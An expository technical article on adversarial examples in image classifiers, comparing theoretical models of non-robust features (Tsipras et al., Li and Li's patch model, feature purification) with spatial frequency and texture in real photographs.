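# Non-robust features in theoretical data models and the high frequencies and textures of real images

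## Adversarial examples, spatial frequency and texture

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In a photograph, the change is usually too faint for a person to notice. A picture of a cat still looks like a cat, but a neural network that labelled the original correctly assigns the altered version to another class. Researchers have studied the effect since 2013 and have offered many explanations. One of the most influential places the cause in the images. On this account, a photograph contains some evidence of its subject that is strong and hard to disturb and some that is weak and easy to reverse, and a network trained in the usual way uses both.

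Theorists study this idea with artificial data, where they can define the strong and weak features and then prove which ones a network will learn. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) build each input from patches that hold either a strong "robust" feature or a weak "non-robust" one. They liken the strong patches to a cat's ears or an elephant's nose. Most other patches, they write, look like random noise to a human observer, "such as the textures of cats and elephants". The proofs don't depend on this comparison, since they concern only the artificial data, but the comparison is what makes them relevant to photographs. It also raises the empirical question of what the weak features correspond to in real images. Two candidates are fine, noise-like detail and surface texture, and Li and Li do not distinguish between them in their remark.

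### Perturbations, budgets and training

A colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each. Networks usually take photographs from ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, at 224 × 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. An adversarial perturbation is a list of the same length that an attacker adds to the image's numbers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which describes a public leaderboard of attack-resistant classifiers, counts a perturbation as successful if it belongs to a fixed set of permitted perturbations and the classifier gives its highest score to a wrong class. Without the restriction to permitted perturbations, an attacker could replace a picture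 of a cat with one of a dog.

The permitted set is almost always every perturbation up to a certain size, called the budget, or ε. The ℓ∞ size of a perturbation is the largest change to any single number in the list. Its ℓ2 size is its ordinary length as a vector, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The leaderboard uses ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ and ε = 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and ε = 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Image files typically distinguish 256 brightness levels, numbered 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each number by up to eight levels, about 3% of the full range. Croce and colleagues took these values from earlier work, where they were set low enough that no perturbation within the budget should change the true label.

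The two measures allow different perturbations. Shifting all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An attacker with that ℓ2 budget can spread it evenly, which changes each number by a little over two brightness levels, or use it all on one number, which changes that number by half its range. Neither measure depends on the perturbation's spatial pattern. Brightening the whole image uniformly by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget, and so does adding a checkerboard that alternates between +8/255 and −8/255 from one pixel to the next.

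Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every permitted perturbation. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, so researchers attack the network and report its accuracy on the attacked images, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy. The most common attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly changes the image slightly in the direction that increases the network's error, and projects it back within the permitted limit whenever the perturbation grows too large.

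Standard training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average loss, a numerical measure of error, on unaltered images. Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training loop. It minimises the average of

max over permitted δ of L(x + δ, y),

where x is the image, y its label, δ the perturbation and L the loss; a few steps of projected gradient descent stand in for the maximum. The effect is large. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trained the same architecture both ways on CIFAR-10. Under attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the standard network got nothing right and the adversarially trained one 70.90%.

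Adversarially trained models are still less accurate on unaltered images than standard models, despite years of improvement. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained models with standard networks of the same or a similar architecture. The average deficit was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% of attacked ones correctly, while the best standard model reaches 99.5% on unaltered images. We would expect such a deficit if adversarial training keeps networks from using weak but genuine evidence, but the deficit doesn't prove this, because adversarial training is also a harder problem to solve.

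### Features that an attacker can reverse

Much of the later work uses definitions from Ilyas and colleagues. They define a feature as any function f that takes an image and returns a number, such as a score for furriness. They state the definitions for two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, and rescale every feature to have mean zero and variance one across the data.

- A feature is *useful* if the average of y · f(x) is at least some ρ greater than zero, so that the feature correlates with the label.
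- A useful feature is *robust* if the average of y · f(x + δ) is still at least some γ greater than zero when the attacker picks the worst permitted δ for each image.
- A feature is *useful but non-robust* if it passes the first test and the attacker can push the second average below zero, so that the feature now points to the wrong class.

The trade-off is easy to see for a linear feature f(x), a weighted sum of the pixel values with weights w. The worst permitted perturbation lowers y · f(x) by ε times the size of w, which is the length of w under an ℓ2 budget and the sum of its absolute values under an ℓ∞ budget. The feature therefore stays useful exactly when ρ is larger than that product. Any useful linear feature is robust only up to some budget, so it makes little sense to call a pattern non-robust without naming the budget. Because every feature has variance one, a pattern that is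 faint in photographs needs large weights, so a small perturbation can reverse it.

To find out whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets. For the "robust" dataset, they started with an adversarially trained network and a CIFAR-10 training image, say of a frog. They picked a second training image at random and changed its pixels step by step until it produced almost the same values as the frog in the network's penultimate layer (the last internal layer before the output). They then added the altered image to the dataset with the label "frog". The features the network used to recognise the frog should now be in the altered image, while the rest of the image comes from a random picture and should carry no information about the label. For the "non-robust" dataset, they repeated the procedure with a standard network. They then trained new networks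 on each dataset and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training data | Training method | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack, ℓ2 ε = 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, ℓ2 ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| "Robust" dataset | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| "Non-robust" dataset | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

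The network in the third row was trained without any attacks, yet it kept a good part of its accuracy under attack. Something about the data had changed, and the fourth row rules out the procedure itself as the explanation.

A second construction isolates the non-robust features more directly. Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, used an attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to change a standard network's answer to another class, and relabelled the image as that class. The resulting dataset looks mislabelled to a person. When the new classes were chosen at random, a network trained on this dataset still reached 63.3% accuracy on the original, correctly labelled test set, compared with 10% for guessing. When the new class was always the next one in the list, the strong, visible features consistently indicated the wrong class, but accuracy was still 43.7%. On Restricted ImageNet, a subset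 grouped into nine broad animal classes, the two figures were 87.9% and 64.4% with an ℓ2 budget of 3.

The relabelling result has held up. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated it on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% with the random version and 33.4% with the harsher version. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, tried random relabelling on five sets of medical images. Their network scored 59.24% on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where chance is 50%.

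The "robust" dataset did less well in Crawford and colleagues' replication. A network trained on it kept 42.2% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 3/255 but only 2.0% at the usual 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. When they used the network trained on the "robust" dataset to generate another such dataset, the images looked like those that a standard network produces, so non-robust features had come back. They argue that robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones, which standard training can use on their own, so a dataset does not determine which features a network will compute from it. In the theorists' artificial data, by contrast, the two kinds of feature are separate from the start.

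Crawford and colleagues also found adversarial examples that seem to involve no feature of the data. They attacked one network and checked whether four others, identical except for their random starting weights, also responded to the altered image. At a budget of 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks barely affected the other four, which suggests these attacks exploited a quirk of the attacked network. At 8/255, the budget most researchers use for CIFAR-10, the share was 0.2%, so nearly all the attacks they measured exploited shared, predictive features.

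These experiments don't establish what the features look like. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature non-robust if it helps a network classify images but a small perturbation can reverse it. That could describe the grain of fur, a faint tint across the whole frame, or a pattern without a name. Looking at the relabelled images reveals little, since they are nearly indistinguishable from the originals.

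### Taking an image apart by frequency

The usual way to look for fine detail in an image is to separate its contents by scale. UMass Boston's *Fourier analysis*, an introductory teaching page, compares the method to chemistry, in that it breaks an image into simple components and can rebuild the image from them. The components are gratings, which are patterns of stripes whose brightness varies smoothly as a sine wave. Each grating has an orientation, a strength, a position and a spatial frequency, which is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. Low frequencies carry the broad layout and high frequencies carry the fine detail. The Fourier transform turns pixel values into a list of gratings, and its inverse turns the list back into pixels without loss. The cosine transform, which JPEG compression uses, does much the same with only cosine waves, so each wave needs just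 one real number.

Which spatial frequencies count as high depends on the image's resolution. The finest stripes a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image can hold alternate at every pixel, giving 16 cycles across the image. A 224-pixel-wide ImageNet photograph can hold 112 cycles, so 16 is fairly coarse there. "High frequencies" may therefore refer to quite different visible structure in the two datasets.

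An image in this form is simple to filter. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) low-pass filter an image by setting to zero every component outside a square window around the lowest frequencies and then transforming back, which blurs the image. For high-pass filtering, they centre the window on the highest frequencies instead. When this window is small, the filtered image is so faint that they had to rescale the pixel values to make it visible.

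That faintness is typical of photographs. The power spectrum of a set of images measures how much brightness or contrast varies at each spatial frequency, and in photographs it falls roughly as 1/f² with frequency f. Doubling the frequency cuts the power to about a quarter and the amplitude to about half, so from 1 cycle per image to 16, the power falls by a factor of about 256. In a typical measurement, *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) found that power across 12,000 patches from a standard photograph collection followed a line with a slope close to −2 on logarithmic axes, over more than a tenfold range of frequency. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) dates the finding to 1987 and gives the usual explanation, that photographs are collages of independent objects whose sizes follow a power law. *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli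 and Olshausen, 2001) attributes the dominance of low frequencies to a simpler fact, that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness.

The main reason to suspect that fine detail contains non-robust features is that high-frequency waves are faint in photographs, and a small perturbation can reverse a feature that depends on a faint pattern. But a faint wave is a non-robust feature only if it also helps predict the class, and the power spectrum contains no information about classes.

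### Why texture is something else

Texture is a pattern that repeats across a surface and that a person can recognise from a small piece of it. The pattern can be fine or coarse. *Lecture 4*, from a University of Michigan computer vision course, introduces frequency by noting that some structures in the visual world repeat quickly and others slowly. The hair on a cat repeats quickly. The patches on a giraffe that fills the frame may repeat only five or ten times across the picture, which puts much of their power at low frequencies, and they remain easy to recognise after a moderate blur. Frequency also depends on distance, so a photographer who steps back from a brick wall raises the spatial frequency of the same brick texture in the image.

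High frequencies do not always come from texture. A sharp edge is an abrupt jump in brightness, and building a jump from smooth waves requires waves of every frequency, including the highest. The silhouette of a black cat against a white wall therefore has a lot of high-frequency content, although it has a clear shape and no texture. Random sensor noise also reaches the highest frequencies, and it is neither an edge nor a surface texture.

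The power spectrum cannot separate these cases, because sets of images that look very different can spread their power over frequencies in nearly the same way. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) recounts an experiment in which the physicist Daniel Ruderman converted every greyscale photograph in a collection to pure black and white. This removed the soft shading and left hard boundaries everywhere, but the power law barely changed. Its exponent differed from 2 by 0.19 before the conversion and by 0.20 after it.

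Yin and colleagues list local textures and "unintuitive high frequency patterns" as separate cues that a network might use, along with colour and shape. Experiments also need to distinguish texture from high frequencies. Blurring a photograph removes both fine fur and sharp outlines, so a network that fails on blurred images may have depended on either. Replacing an object's surface pattern can change low frequencies as well as high ones, so a network misled by the change may not be sensitive to high frequencies at all.

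## The patch model and what it implies about photographs

Li and Li's model grew out of a simpler one that has no patches. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) asked why adversarially trained networks lose accuracy on unaltered images. Their explanation uses inputs with one strong coordinate and many weak ones.

### One strong coordinate and many weak ones

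Each input has a label y, either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 coordinates:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y with probability 1 − p

xᵢ ~ N(ηy, 1) for each of the other d coordinates

The first coordinate is strong: it matches the label with probability p, and Tsipras and colleagues use p = 0.95 as their example. Every other coordinate is weak, consisting of random noise with a standard deviation of 1 plus a small shift η towards the label. If there are 10,000 weak coordinates and η is 0.03, each one has the right sign only about 51% of the time. Averaging them reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01 but leaves the shift at 0.03, so the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time, while a classifier that uses only the strong coordinate is right at most 95% of the time.

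An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 2η, which is 0.06 here, can shift the mean of every weak coordinate against the label, from 0.03 to −0.03. The average of the weak coordinates then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The same shift only moves the strong coordinate from 1 to 0.94.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier faces this trade-off. If a classifier's accuracy on unaltered inputs is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy under attack is at most δ · p/(1 − p). Suppose p = 0.95 and the classifier has 99% accuracy. The strong coordinate is wrong on 5% of inputs, but the classifier errs on only 1%, so it must follow the weak coordinates on at least four-fifths of that 5%. The attack makes the other 95% of inputs look exactly like these cases, with the strong coordinate indicating one class and the weak ones the other. The classifier therefore follows the weak coordinates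 on at least four-fifths of those inputs too, but there they are wrong, so its accuracy under attack is at most 19%.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that a linear classifier (a soft-margin support vector machine) trained to minimise the ordinary loss has over 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs and under 1% under attack. Adversarial training, which minimises the worst-case loss instead, gives accuracy p in both cases.

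This last result assumes that training finds the exact optimum. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues) studies what happens on similar data when the attacker and the classifier take turns instead. The attacker pushes the weak coordinates past zero, the refitted classifier reverses its weights on them, and the attacker then pushes them the other way. With enough weak coordinates and strong enough regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the process never converges. In their simulation, the classifier trained this way had 100% accuracy on unaltered inputs and 0% under attack.

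Tsipras and colleagues also compared their model with real data, using linear classifiers that distinguish fives from sevens in MNIST, a widely used set of handwritten digit images. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. The features in this test are individual pixels, so a weak feature is a pixel that barely correlates with the label, wherever it lies in the image. The artificial model has no spatial frequencies or textures, because its coordinates have no locations and can be shuffled without changing anything.

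### Strong and weak patches

Patches bring the model closer to an image. Li and Li took the format from *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020), which used it to explain why averaging several networks improves accuracy. Its features were visible parts, such as a car's wheels, headlights and windows, and each appeared in a few patches. Li and Li added a second type of feature, which an attacker can reverse.

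Their inputs consist of P patches, each a list of d numbers, and belong to one of k classes. Every class y has a robust feature u_y and a non-robust feature v_y. Both are vectors of length 1, and each lies along its own coordinate axis. A patch p takes one of two forms:

x_p = α_p u_y + ξ_p (robust patch)

x_p = β_p v_y + ξ_p (non-robust patch)

The coefficients α and β set the strength of the feature, and ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Three assumptions make one feature robust and the other not:

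- The robust feature is much stronger in any patch that contains it: α ≫ β.
- The non-robust feature is denser. The sum of β^τ over the non-robust patches is much larger than the sum of α^τ over the robust ones, for some power τ. The proofs take τ to be at least 3.
- The attacker's ℓ∞ budget ε lies between the two strengths, so that α ≫ ε > β. Both ε and β are of the same order as σ√d, the typical length of the noise in a patch.

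The density assumption is strict when τ = 3. If a robust feature is ten times as strong as the non-robust one, the assumption requires more than a thousand non-robust patches for every robust patch. If τ were 0, it would only require more non-robust patches than robust ones. A 224 × 224 pixel photograph divides into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. If just one of them is robust, its feature can be at most about 5.8 times as strong as the non-robust feature in the other 195.

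Under the third assumption, the weak patches are "noise-like" in the sense that the non-robust feature is hard to notice in the patch as a whole but easy to use once a network has found it. Li and Li also ran a simulation with d = 100 and σ = 0.1, so the noise in a patch has a length of about 1. The feature has strength 1 too, so it makes up about half of the patch's energy. But the noise is spread over 100 coordinates, while the feature is in just one, where the noise is only 0.1. In the output of a filter that picks out that coordinate, the feature is therefore ten times as strong as the noise.

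### Why standard training learns the weak feature

The network in the model has two layers. It compares every patch with a set of filters and adds up the responses. The score for class i is

F_i(X) = Σ_r Σ_p h(w_{i,r} · x_p),

where w_{i,r} is the r-th filter for that class. The function h is zero for negative inputs, grows as the cube of small positive ones, and becomes a straight line for large ones. All patches share the same filters, so rearranging the patches leaves the scores unchanged.

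Training starts from small random filters. Apart from noise and traces of other classes' features, each filter for class i soon has the form A·u_i + B·v_i, and the question is whether A or B grows faster. Early in training, one step of gradient descent changes them roughly as follows:

A increases by c · A² · (sum of α³ over the robust patches)

B increases by c · B² · (sum of β³ over the non-robust patches)

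The factor c is the same in both lines and shrinks towards zero as the network fits its training data. One factor of α comes from the patch, because gradient descent adds a multiple of the patch to the filter. The other two come from the slope of the cubic h, which is proportional to (αA)².

Li and Li's simulation has two classes and 16 patches per input. One patch is robust with α = 2, and the other 15 are non-robust with β = 1. The sum is 2³ = 8 for the robust feature and 15 × 1³ = 15 for the non-robust feature. The non-robust feature's advantage is less than two to one, but it compounds because each weight grows in proportion to its own square. Suppose A and B both start at 0.025, about the largest value to expect among the simulation's 100 random filters per class. Solving the two equations shows that when B reaches 1, A has only doubled, to about 0.05. By then the network classifies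 its training data well, so c is close to zero and A grows very slowly.

The result depends on these particular numbers. If h grew as the fourth power, the comparison would be 2⁴ = 16 against 15, and the robust feature would have a slight advantage. The order would also reverse if A happened to start at more than 15/8 of B. The proofs exclude such cases by assuming that the non-robust sum is much larger. So standard training favors v because v is common enough to make up for its weakness, and the argument doesn't depend on how fine a pattern is.

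Li and Li's general result, Theorem 4.3, is that for large enough d, standard training almost certainly produces a network that fits its training data perfectly and classifies new inputs with an error close to zero. The network does equally well when the robust feature is missing from the input. An attacker can fool it on nearly every input by removing β of v_y from each non-robust patch and adding ε of v_y′, the non-robust feature of some other class y′, while leaving the robust patches unchanged.

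In the simulation, ε is 1.2. If a network has one filter per class, with A = 0.05 and B = 1, and we ignore the noise, the true class scores 5 before the attack and the other class scores 0. The attack replaces 15 patches of strength 1 for the true class with 15 patches of strength 1.2 for the other. The true class then scores about 0.0003, from the one robust patch, and the other class scores 8. The attacker doesn't need to know the network's weights, which may help explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

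This perturbation is small only by the ℓ∞ measure. Its ℓ2 length in the simulation is about 6.0, slightly more than that of the unaltered input (about 5.9, noise included). On CIFAR-10, the longest perturbation at the usual budget of 8/255 is only about 6% as long as a uniform mid-grey image. In the model, "small" means weaker than the robust feature in a single patch, not faint like a real adversarial perturbation.

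### Why adversarial training stops it

For adversarial training, Li and Li use a single-step gradient attack, which lowers the score of the true class by subtracting some of u_y and v_y from the patches. The amount it subtracts depends on how strongly the network responds to each feature, up to a maximum of ε. Training then has two phases.

At first all the filters are weak, so the attack subtracts almost nothing and the network learns v as it would in standard training. Once B has grown past a certain size, the attack uses its full budget on v. Because ε exceeds β, this removes the feature completely, and B stops growing. The attack on u can also reach its full budget, but α is larger than ε, so some of u always remains. In the simulation, the sum for the robust feature falls from 2³ = 8 to (2 − 1.2)³ ≈ 0.5, and the sum for the non-robust feature falls from 15 to 0. The robust feature now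 contributes only a sixteenth of what it did before, but nothing else is growing, so A eventually overtakes B.

In the simulation, the network had perfect accuracy on unaltered inputs and zero accuracy under attack for roughly the first 150 of 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). After that, the weight on the non-robust feature levelled off while the weight on the robust feature and the accuracy under attack both rose. Theorem 4.4 is the general claim that adversarial training ends with a network that has learned the robust features and classifies nearly every input correctly under any perturbation within the budget.

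B stops growing in this account but doesn't return to zero, whereas the weak coordinates have zero weight at the exact optimum for Tsipras and colleagues' data. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) offers a related explanation for networks in superposition, meaning they store more features than they have dimensions. Non-robust features raise the adversarial loss whenever an attacker flips them, and they interfere with the features stored alongside them, so adversarially trained networks drop them. Both explanations predict less reliance on non-robust features, but they differ on how much should remain.

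### An attack that writes in the other class's robust feature

Theorem 4.4 covers every perturbation within the budget, including some that never occur in training. The training attack only lowers the score of the true class, but an attacker could also add another class's robust feature, u_y′, to every patch. This would be like drawing an elephant's trunk very faintly in each part of a photograph of a cat.

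Li and Li's appendix analyses an idealised robust classifier, whose filter for each class is a large multiple of that class's u. Suppose R of the P patches are robust. The attacker removes ε of u_y from each of those, which leaves the true class with a score proportional to R(α − ε). Adding ε of u_y′ to all P patches gives the other class a score proportional to Pε. The classifier is right only if the first score is larger, which means

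α/ε > 1 + P/R.

With one robust patch out of 16, α would have to be more than 17 times ε. In the simulation it is 1.67 times ε, and the two scores are in the ratio 0.8 to 19.2, so the attacker wins easily.

The appendix avoids this problem by treating P as a constant and dropping it from the bound. That would be valid if α/ε could be arbitrarily large, but the density assumption limits it. The assumption requires (α/β)³ to be smaller than the number of non-robust patches per robust patch, which is P/R − 1. Since β is less than ε, a classifier that withstands the attack would need α/β to be larger than 1 + P/R. These two conditions can't both hold for any number of patches. In the simulation, α would have to exceed 20.4 for a classifier to withstand the attack, and the comparison that made standard training prefer v would change from 8 against 15 to about 8,500 against 15.

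The argument about standard training is unaffected, and so is the mechanism by which adversarial training stops v and lets u grow. Only the guarantee against every perturbation is in doubt. Li and Li report that accuracy rose under a standard multi-step attack in their simulation. Judging by the arithmetic, a better attack would probably lower it again, unless the trained network differs from the idealised one in some important way. A network that ignored all responses below some threshold could withstand faint copies of u_y′ if α were more than twice ε, but the model's network has no such threshold.

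Later theory has used simpler versions of the patch model. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) studies how a robust network can serve as a teacher for a smaller one. Each input has one patch with a robust feature, and the other patches contain noise unrelated to the label. Attacks during training may change only the patch with the feature. A network in this setting becomes vulnerable by memorising the noise in its training examples. The patch format therefore does not require the other patches to contain textures or any other useful evidence.

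### The comparison with textures

Li and Li compare the non-robust patches to animal textures "blended into a random background". In one of their diagrams, they label the two kinds of feature "semantically-aligned" and "noise-like".

The mathematics doesn't specify a spatial frequency for either kind of feature. Each feature lies along one coordinate axis of its patch. If the coordinates are pixel values, u is one bright pixel and v is another. A single bright pixel contains all spatial frequencies in equal strength, so the two features would have identical spectra. If the coordinates stand for something else, such as the outputs of an earlier layer, either feature could have any frequency. Whether a pattern is robust in the model depends on its strength relative to the budget. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, black and white stripes that vary by 0.2 around the average are robust however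 narrow they are, while a smooth change of 0.01 across the whole frame is not.

Texture fits the model somewhat better, since it covers many patches and the model's non-robust feature is dense. But the model also requires the feature to be weak, and many textures aren't. A zebra's stripes are both dense and strong, a combination the model leaves out. If the model included such a feature, we would expect both standard and adversarially trained networks to learn it. The model also repeats the same vector v_y, with the same sign, in every non-robust patch. Real fur changes direction from place to place, and its light and dark strands fall differently in each patch, so a single filter would respond to some patches and not others.

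The robust feature in the model is a local pattern in one patch, not a shape in the usual sense. If the feature were a cat's ear, the network would give the same scores with the ear under the cat's feet. Experiments that compare an object's overall outline with its surface pattern therefore test a contrast that the model doesn't contain.

### The test on real images

Li and Li tested their theory on real images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers from street photographs). Nobody can identify u and v in a real image, so they constructed "robust" and "non-robust" images much as Ilyas and colleagues did, by matching the internal values of an adversarially trained network and a standard one, respectively. They then trained new networks and measured how well these classified each kind of image.

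| Dataset | Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on "non-robust" images | Accuracy on "robust" images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.56% | 0.04% | 88.11% | 44.61% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 99.41% | 94.43% | 39.49% | 69.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 95.74% | 0.00% | 91.79% | 61.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 86.28% | 45.13% | 10.88% | 67.88% |
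| SVHN | Standard | 96.84% | 0.16% | 73.91% | 65.38% |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 91.99% | 58.55% | 35.50% | 77.04% |

On all three datasets, standard networks do better on the "non-robust" images and adversarially trained networks do better on the "robust" ones, as the theory predicts. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network's accuracy on the "non-robust" images is close to the 10% that guessing would give. The sizes of the differences match the theory less well. In the model, a standard network learns almost nothing about the robust feature, but the real standard networks classified 45% to 65% of the "robust" images correctly. On SVHN, the gap between the two kinds of images is under nine percentage points.

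Li and Li also used the two kinds of feature to attack CIFAR-10 networks, with a budget of 8/255. They altered an image until its internal values in a reference network approached those of an image from a chosen class. With a standard reference network, a separately trained standard network classified the altered dog images as cats 80.36% of the time. With an adversarially trained reference network, the figure was 9.58%. When the target was itself adversarially trained, the order reversed, with success rates of 15.16% for the standard reference and 26.00% for the adversarially trained one. (These figures come from their table; the text quotes the wrong row for one of the attacks.) We would expect this reversal if attackers can sometimes add another class's robust features to an image. However, in two of the four class pairs they tested, those involving cars and planes, no attack on the adversarially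 trained network succeeded more than 3% of the time.

Neither experiment shows what the features look like. Li and Li call an image "non-robust" because it reproduces the internal values of a standard network, then test whether another standard network recognises it. If it does, the separately trained networks use similar evidence, but that evidence could be high-frequency detail, texture, a faint colour cast or a mixture of all three, and the results in the table would be the same. Li and Li did not filter the images, measure their spectra or separate texture from shape.

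Their illustrations of an elephant and a cat show non-robust features that look like noise. They made these pictures by starting from random noise and adjusting it until a network's internal values matched those for a photograph. The search changes only what the network responds to, so some of the visible noise may be left over from the start. The starting noise can't explain everything, because the same procedure with an adversarially trained network produced recognisable animals. Still, judging by eye that a picture looks noisy doesn't measure its frequency content.

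### Six predictions

If the patch model describes photographs and its non-robust features are high frequencies or textures, then six things should be true of real images and networks. Experimenters can test each one separately.

1. Non-robust features are small. Their strength β is below the budget, so an attacker can cancel them. The test is to restrict an attack to one band of frequencies, or to the surface pattern of an object, and record how large the budget must be before accuracy collapses.

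2. They are dense. The same weak evidence appears in most patches of the image. Covering or scrambling a growing share of an image should therefore reduce a standard network's accuracy gradually, and successful perturbations should be spread over the frame instead of concentrated on a few parts.

3. They are predictive alone. In the model, v identifies the class even when u is absent. Researchers can train and test networks on images that contain only high frequencies, or only texture, and compare the accuracy with guessing.

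4. Standard training prefers them. The test is to show a standard network images in which two kinds of evidence disagree, such as the coarse content of one class with the fine detail of another, or the shape of one class with the texture of another (a cue-conflict image). The network should usually choose the class that the fine detail or texture indicates.

5. Adversarial training suppresses them. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture should respond less to the suspected features in all of these tests. Its perturbation spectrum, meaning how the energy of a successful perturbation is distributed over spatial frequencies, should also move away from them.

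6. They are separable from robust features. In the model, u and v occupy different patches and different coordinates, so it is possible to delete one and leave the other intact. If high frequencies are the non-robust features, a network trained on low-pass filtered images should be much harder to attack, and transplanting the fine detail of one photograph into another should change a standard network's answer but not an adversarially trained one's.

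## A rival model that puts the weakness in the network's weights

All six predictions depend on a photograph containing a weak ingredient that an attacker can reverse. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) proposes a theory that doesn't need one. Everything in its data except the noise is strong, but standard training leaves faint traces of unrelated features in each neuron's weights, so a small perturbation can still fool the network. Yuanzhi Li later co-wrote the patch model.

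### Sparse inputs and dense mixtures

The inputs follow a sparse coding model, which researchers have long used for images, text and speech:

x = Mz + ξ

The columns of M are d patterns, or dictionary elements, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. In an image, we can think of them as small building blocks such as edges in particular places. The vector z lists how much of each element the input contains, and ξ is random noise. Only about k entries of z are nonzero, where k is less than √d, and each of those has a size between 1/√k and 1, so an element is either absent or clearly present. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of z, with weights w*_j that are all of similar size.

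The network has two layers. Each neuron compares the input with its weights and outputs zero unless the response passes a threshold. If a neuron's weights match a single dictionary element, the threshold removes noise and small perturbations whenever that element is absent, so a robust solution exists.

Standard training comes close to this solution but does not reach it. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that many neurons end up, after rescaling, with weights of roughly the form

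w ≈ M_j + c · (sum of w*_i M_i over all the other elements i),

where c is of the order of k/d. The first term is the neuron's main feature. The second is the dense mixture, a tiny amount of almost every other element, each with the sign that favours the correct label.

The mixture comes from gradient descent. Each training step adds a multiple of the input to the weights of the active neurons, with a sign that depends on the label. An element with a positive w* is positive slightly more often in inputs labelled +1, so on average each step adds a little of every element. The mixture barely improves accuracy, but gradient descent still adds it because of this correlation. Allen-Zhu and Li show that the mixture builds up even with unlimited training data, so overfitting can't explain it.

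### A numerical example

Suppose there are a million dictionary elements, and an input contains 400 of them, 210 at strength 0.05 and 190 at strength −0.05, so the input has length 1. If every w*_j is 1, the label is the sign of the summed strengths. The sum is 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the label is positive. The network has one neuron per element. Each neuron passes on its response if the magnitude is at least 0.025, and the network adds up the results. We ignore the noise.

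If every neuron is pure, the score is 1. If each neuron also has a weight of 0.0002 on every other element, which is of the order of k/d (0.0004 here), this mixture changes each response to this input by only 0.0002 × 1 = 0.0002. Neurons whose element is absent stay far below the threshold, and the 400 active neurons together raise the score by 0.08.

The attacker subtracts 0.00002 from the strength of every element. This perturbation has a length of 0.02, or 2% of the input's length. But each mixture adds up a million of these changes, so every response falls by 0.0002 × 1,000,000 × 0.00002 = 0.004. Over 400 active neurons, that lowers the score by 1.6.

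| Network | Score, unaltered input | Score under this attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pure neurons | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Neurons with dense mixtures | 1.08 | −0.53 |

The pure network would also withstand the best attack of length 0.02, which weakens the 400 elements that are present but can't bring the network's score below 0.6. Yet the mixture makes up only about 4% of the squared length of each neuron's weights.

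Allen-Zhu and Li prove the general version for large d. Standard training produces a network with nearly perfect accuracy on unaltered inputs but almost no accuracy under attack. Adversarial training then makes the network robust to every perturbation up to a given ℓ2 size while changing its weights only slightly. They call this feature purification because the network had already learned the main features. The attack in their proof depends on the dictionary and the labels but not on the network's starting weights, so it also fools separately trained networks.

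Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming a particular training algorithm. On similar data, many networks come close to the lowest possible loss on unaltered inputs, including networks whose neurons mix several features. In the networks that also come close to the lowest possible loss under attack, almost every neuron has at most one feature. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, also attribute the weakness to gradient descent, but in their theory a neuron stores an average of several individually informative features, and the attacker shifts the input against that average.

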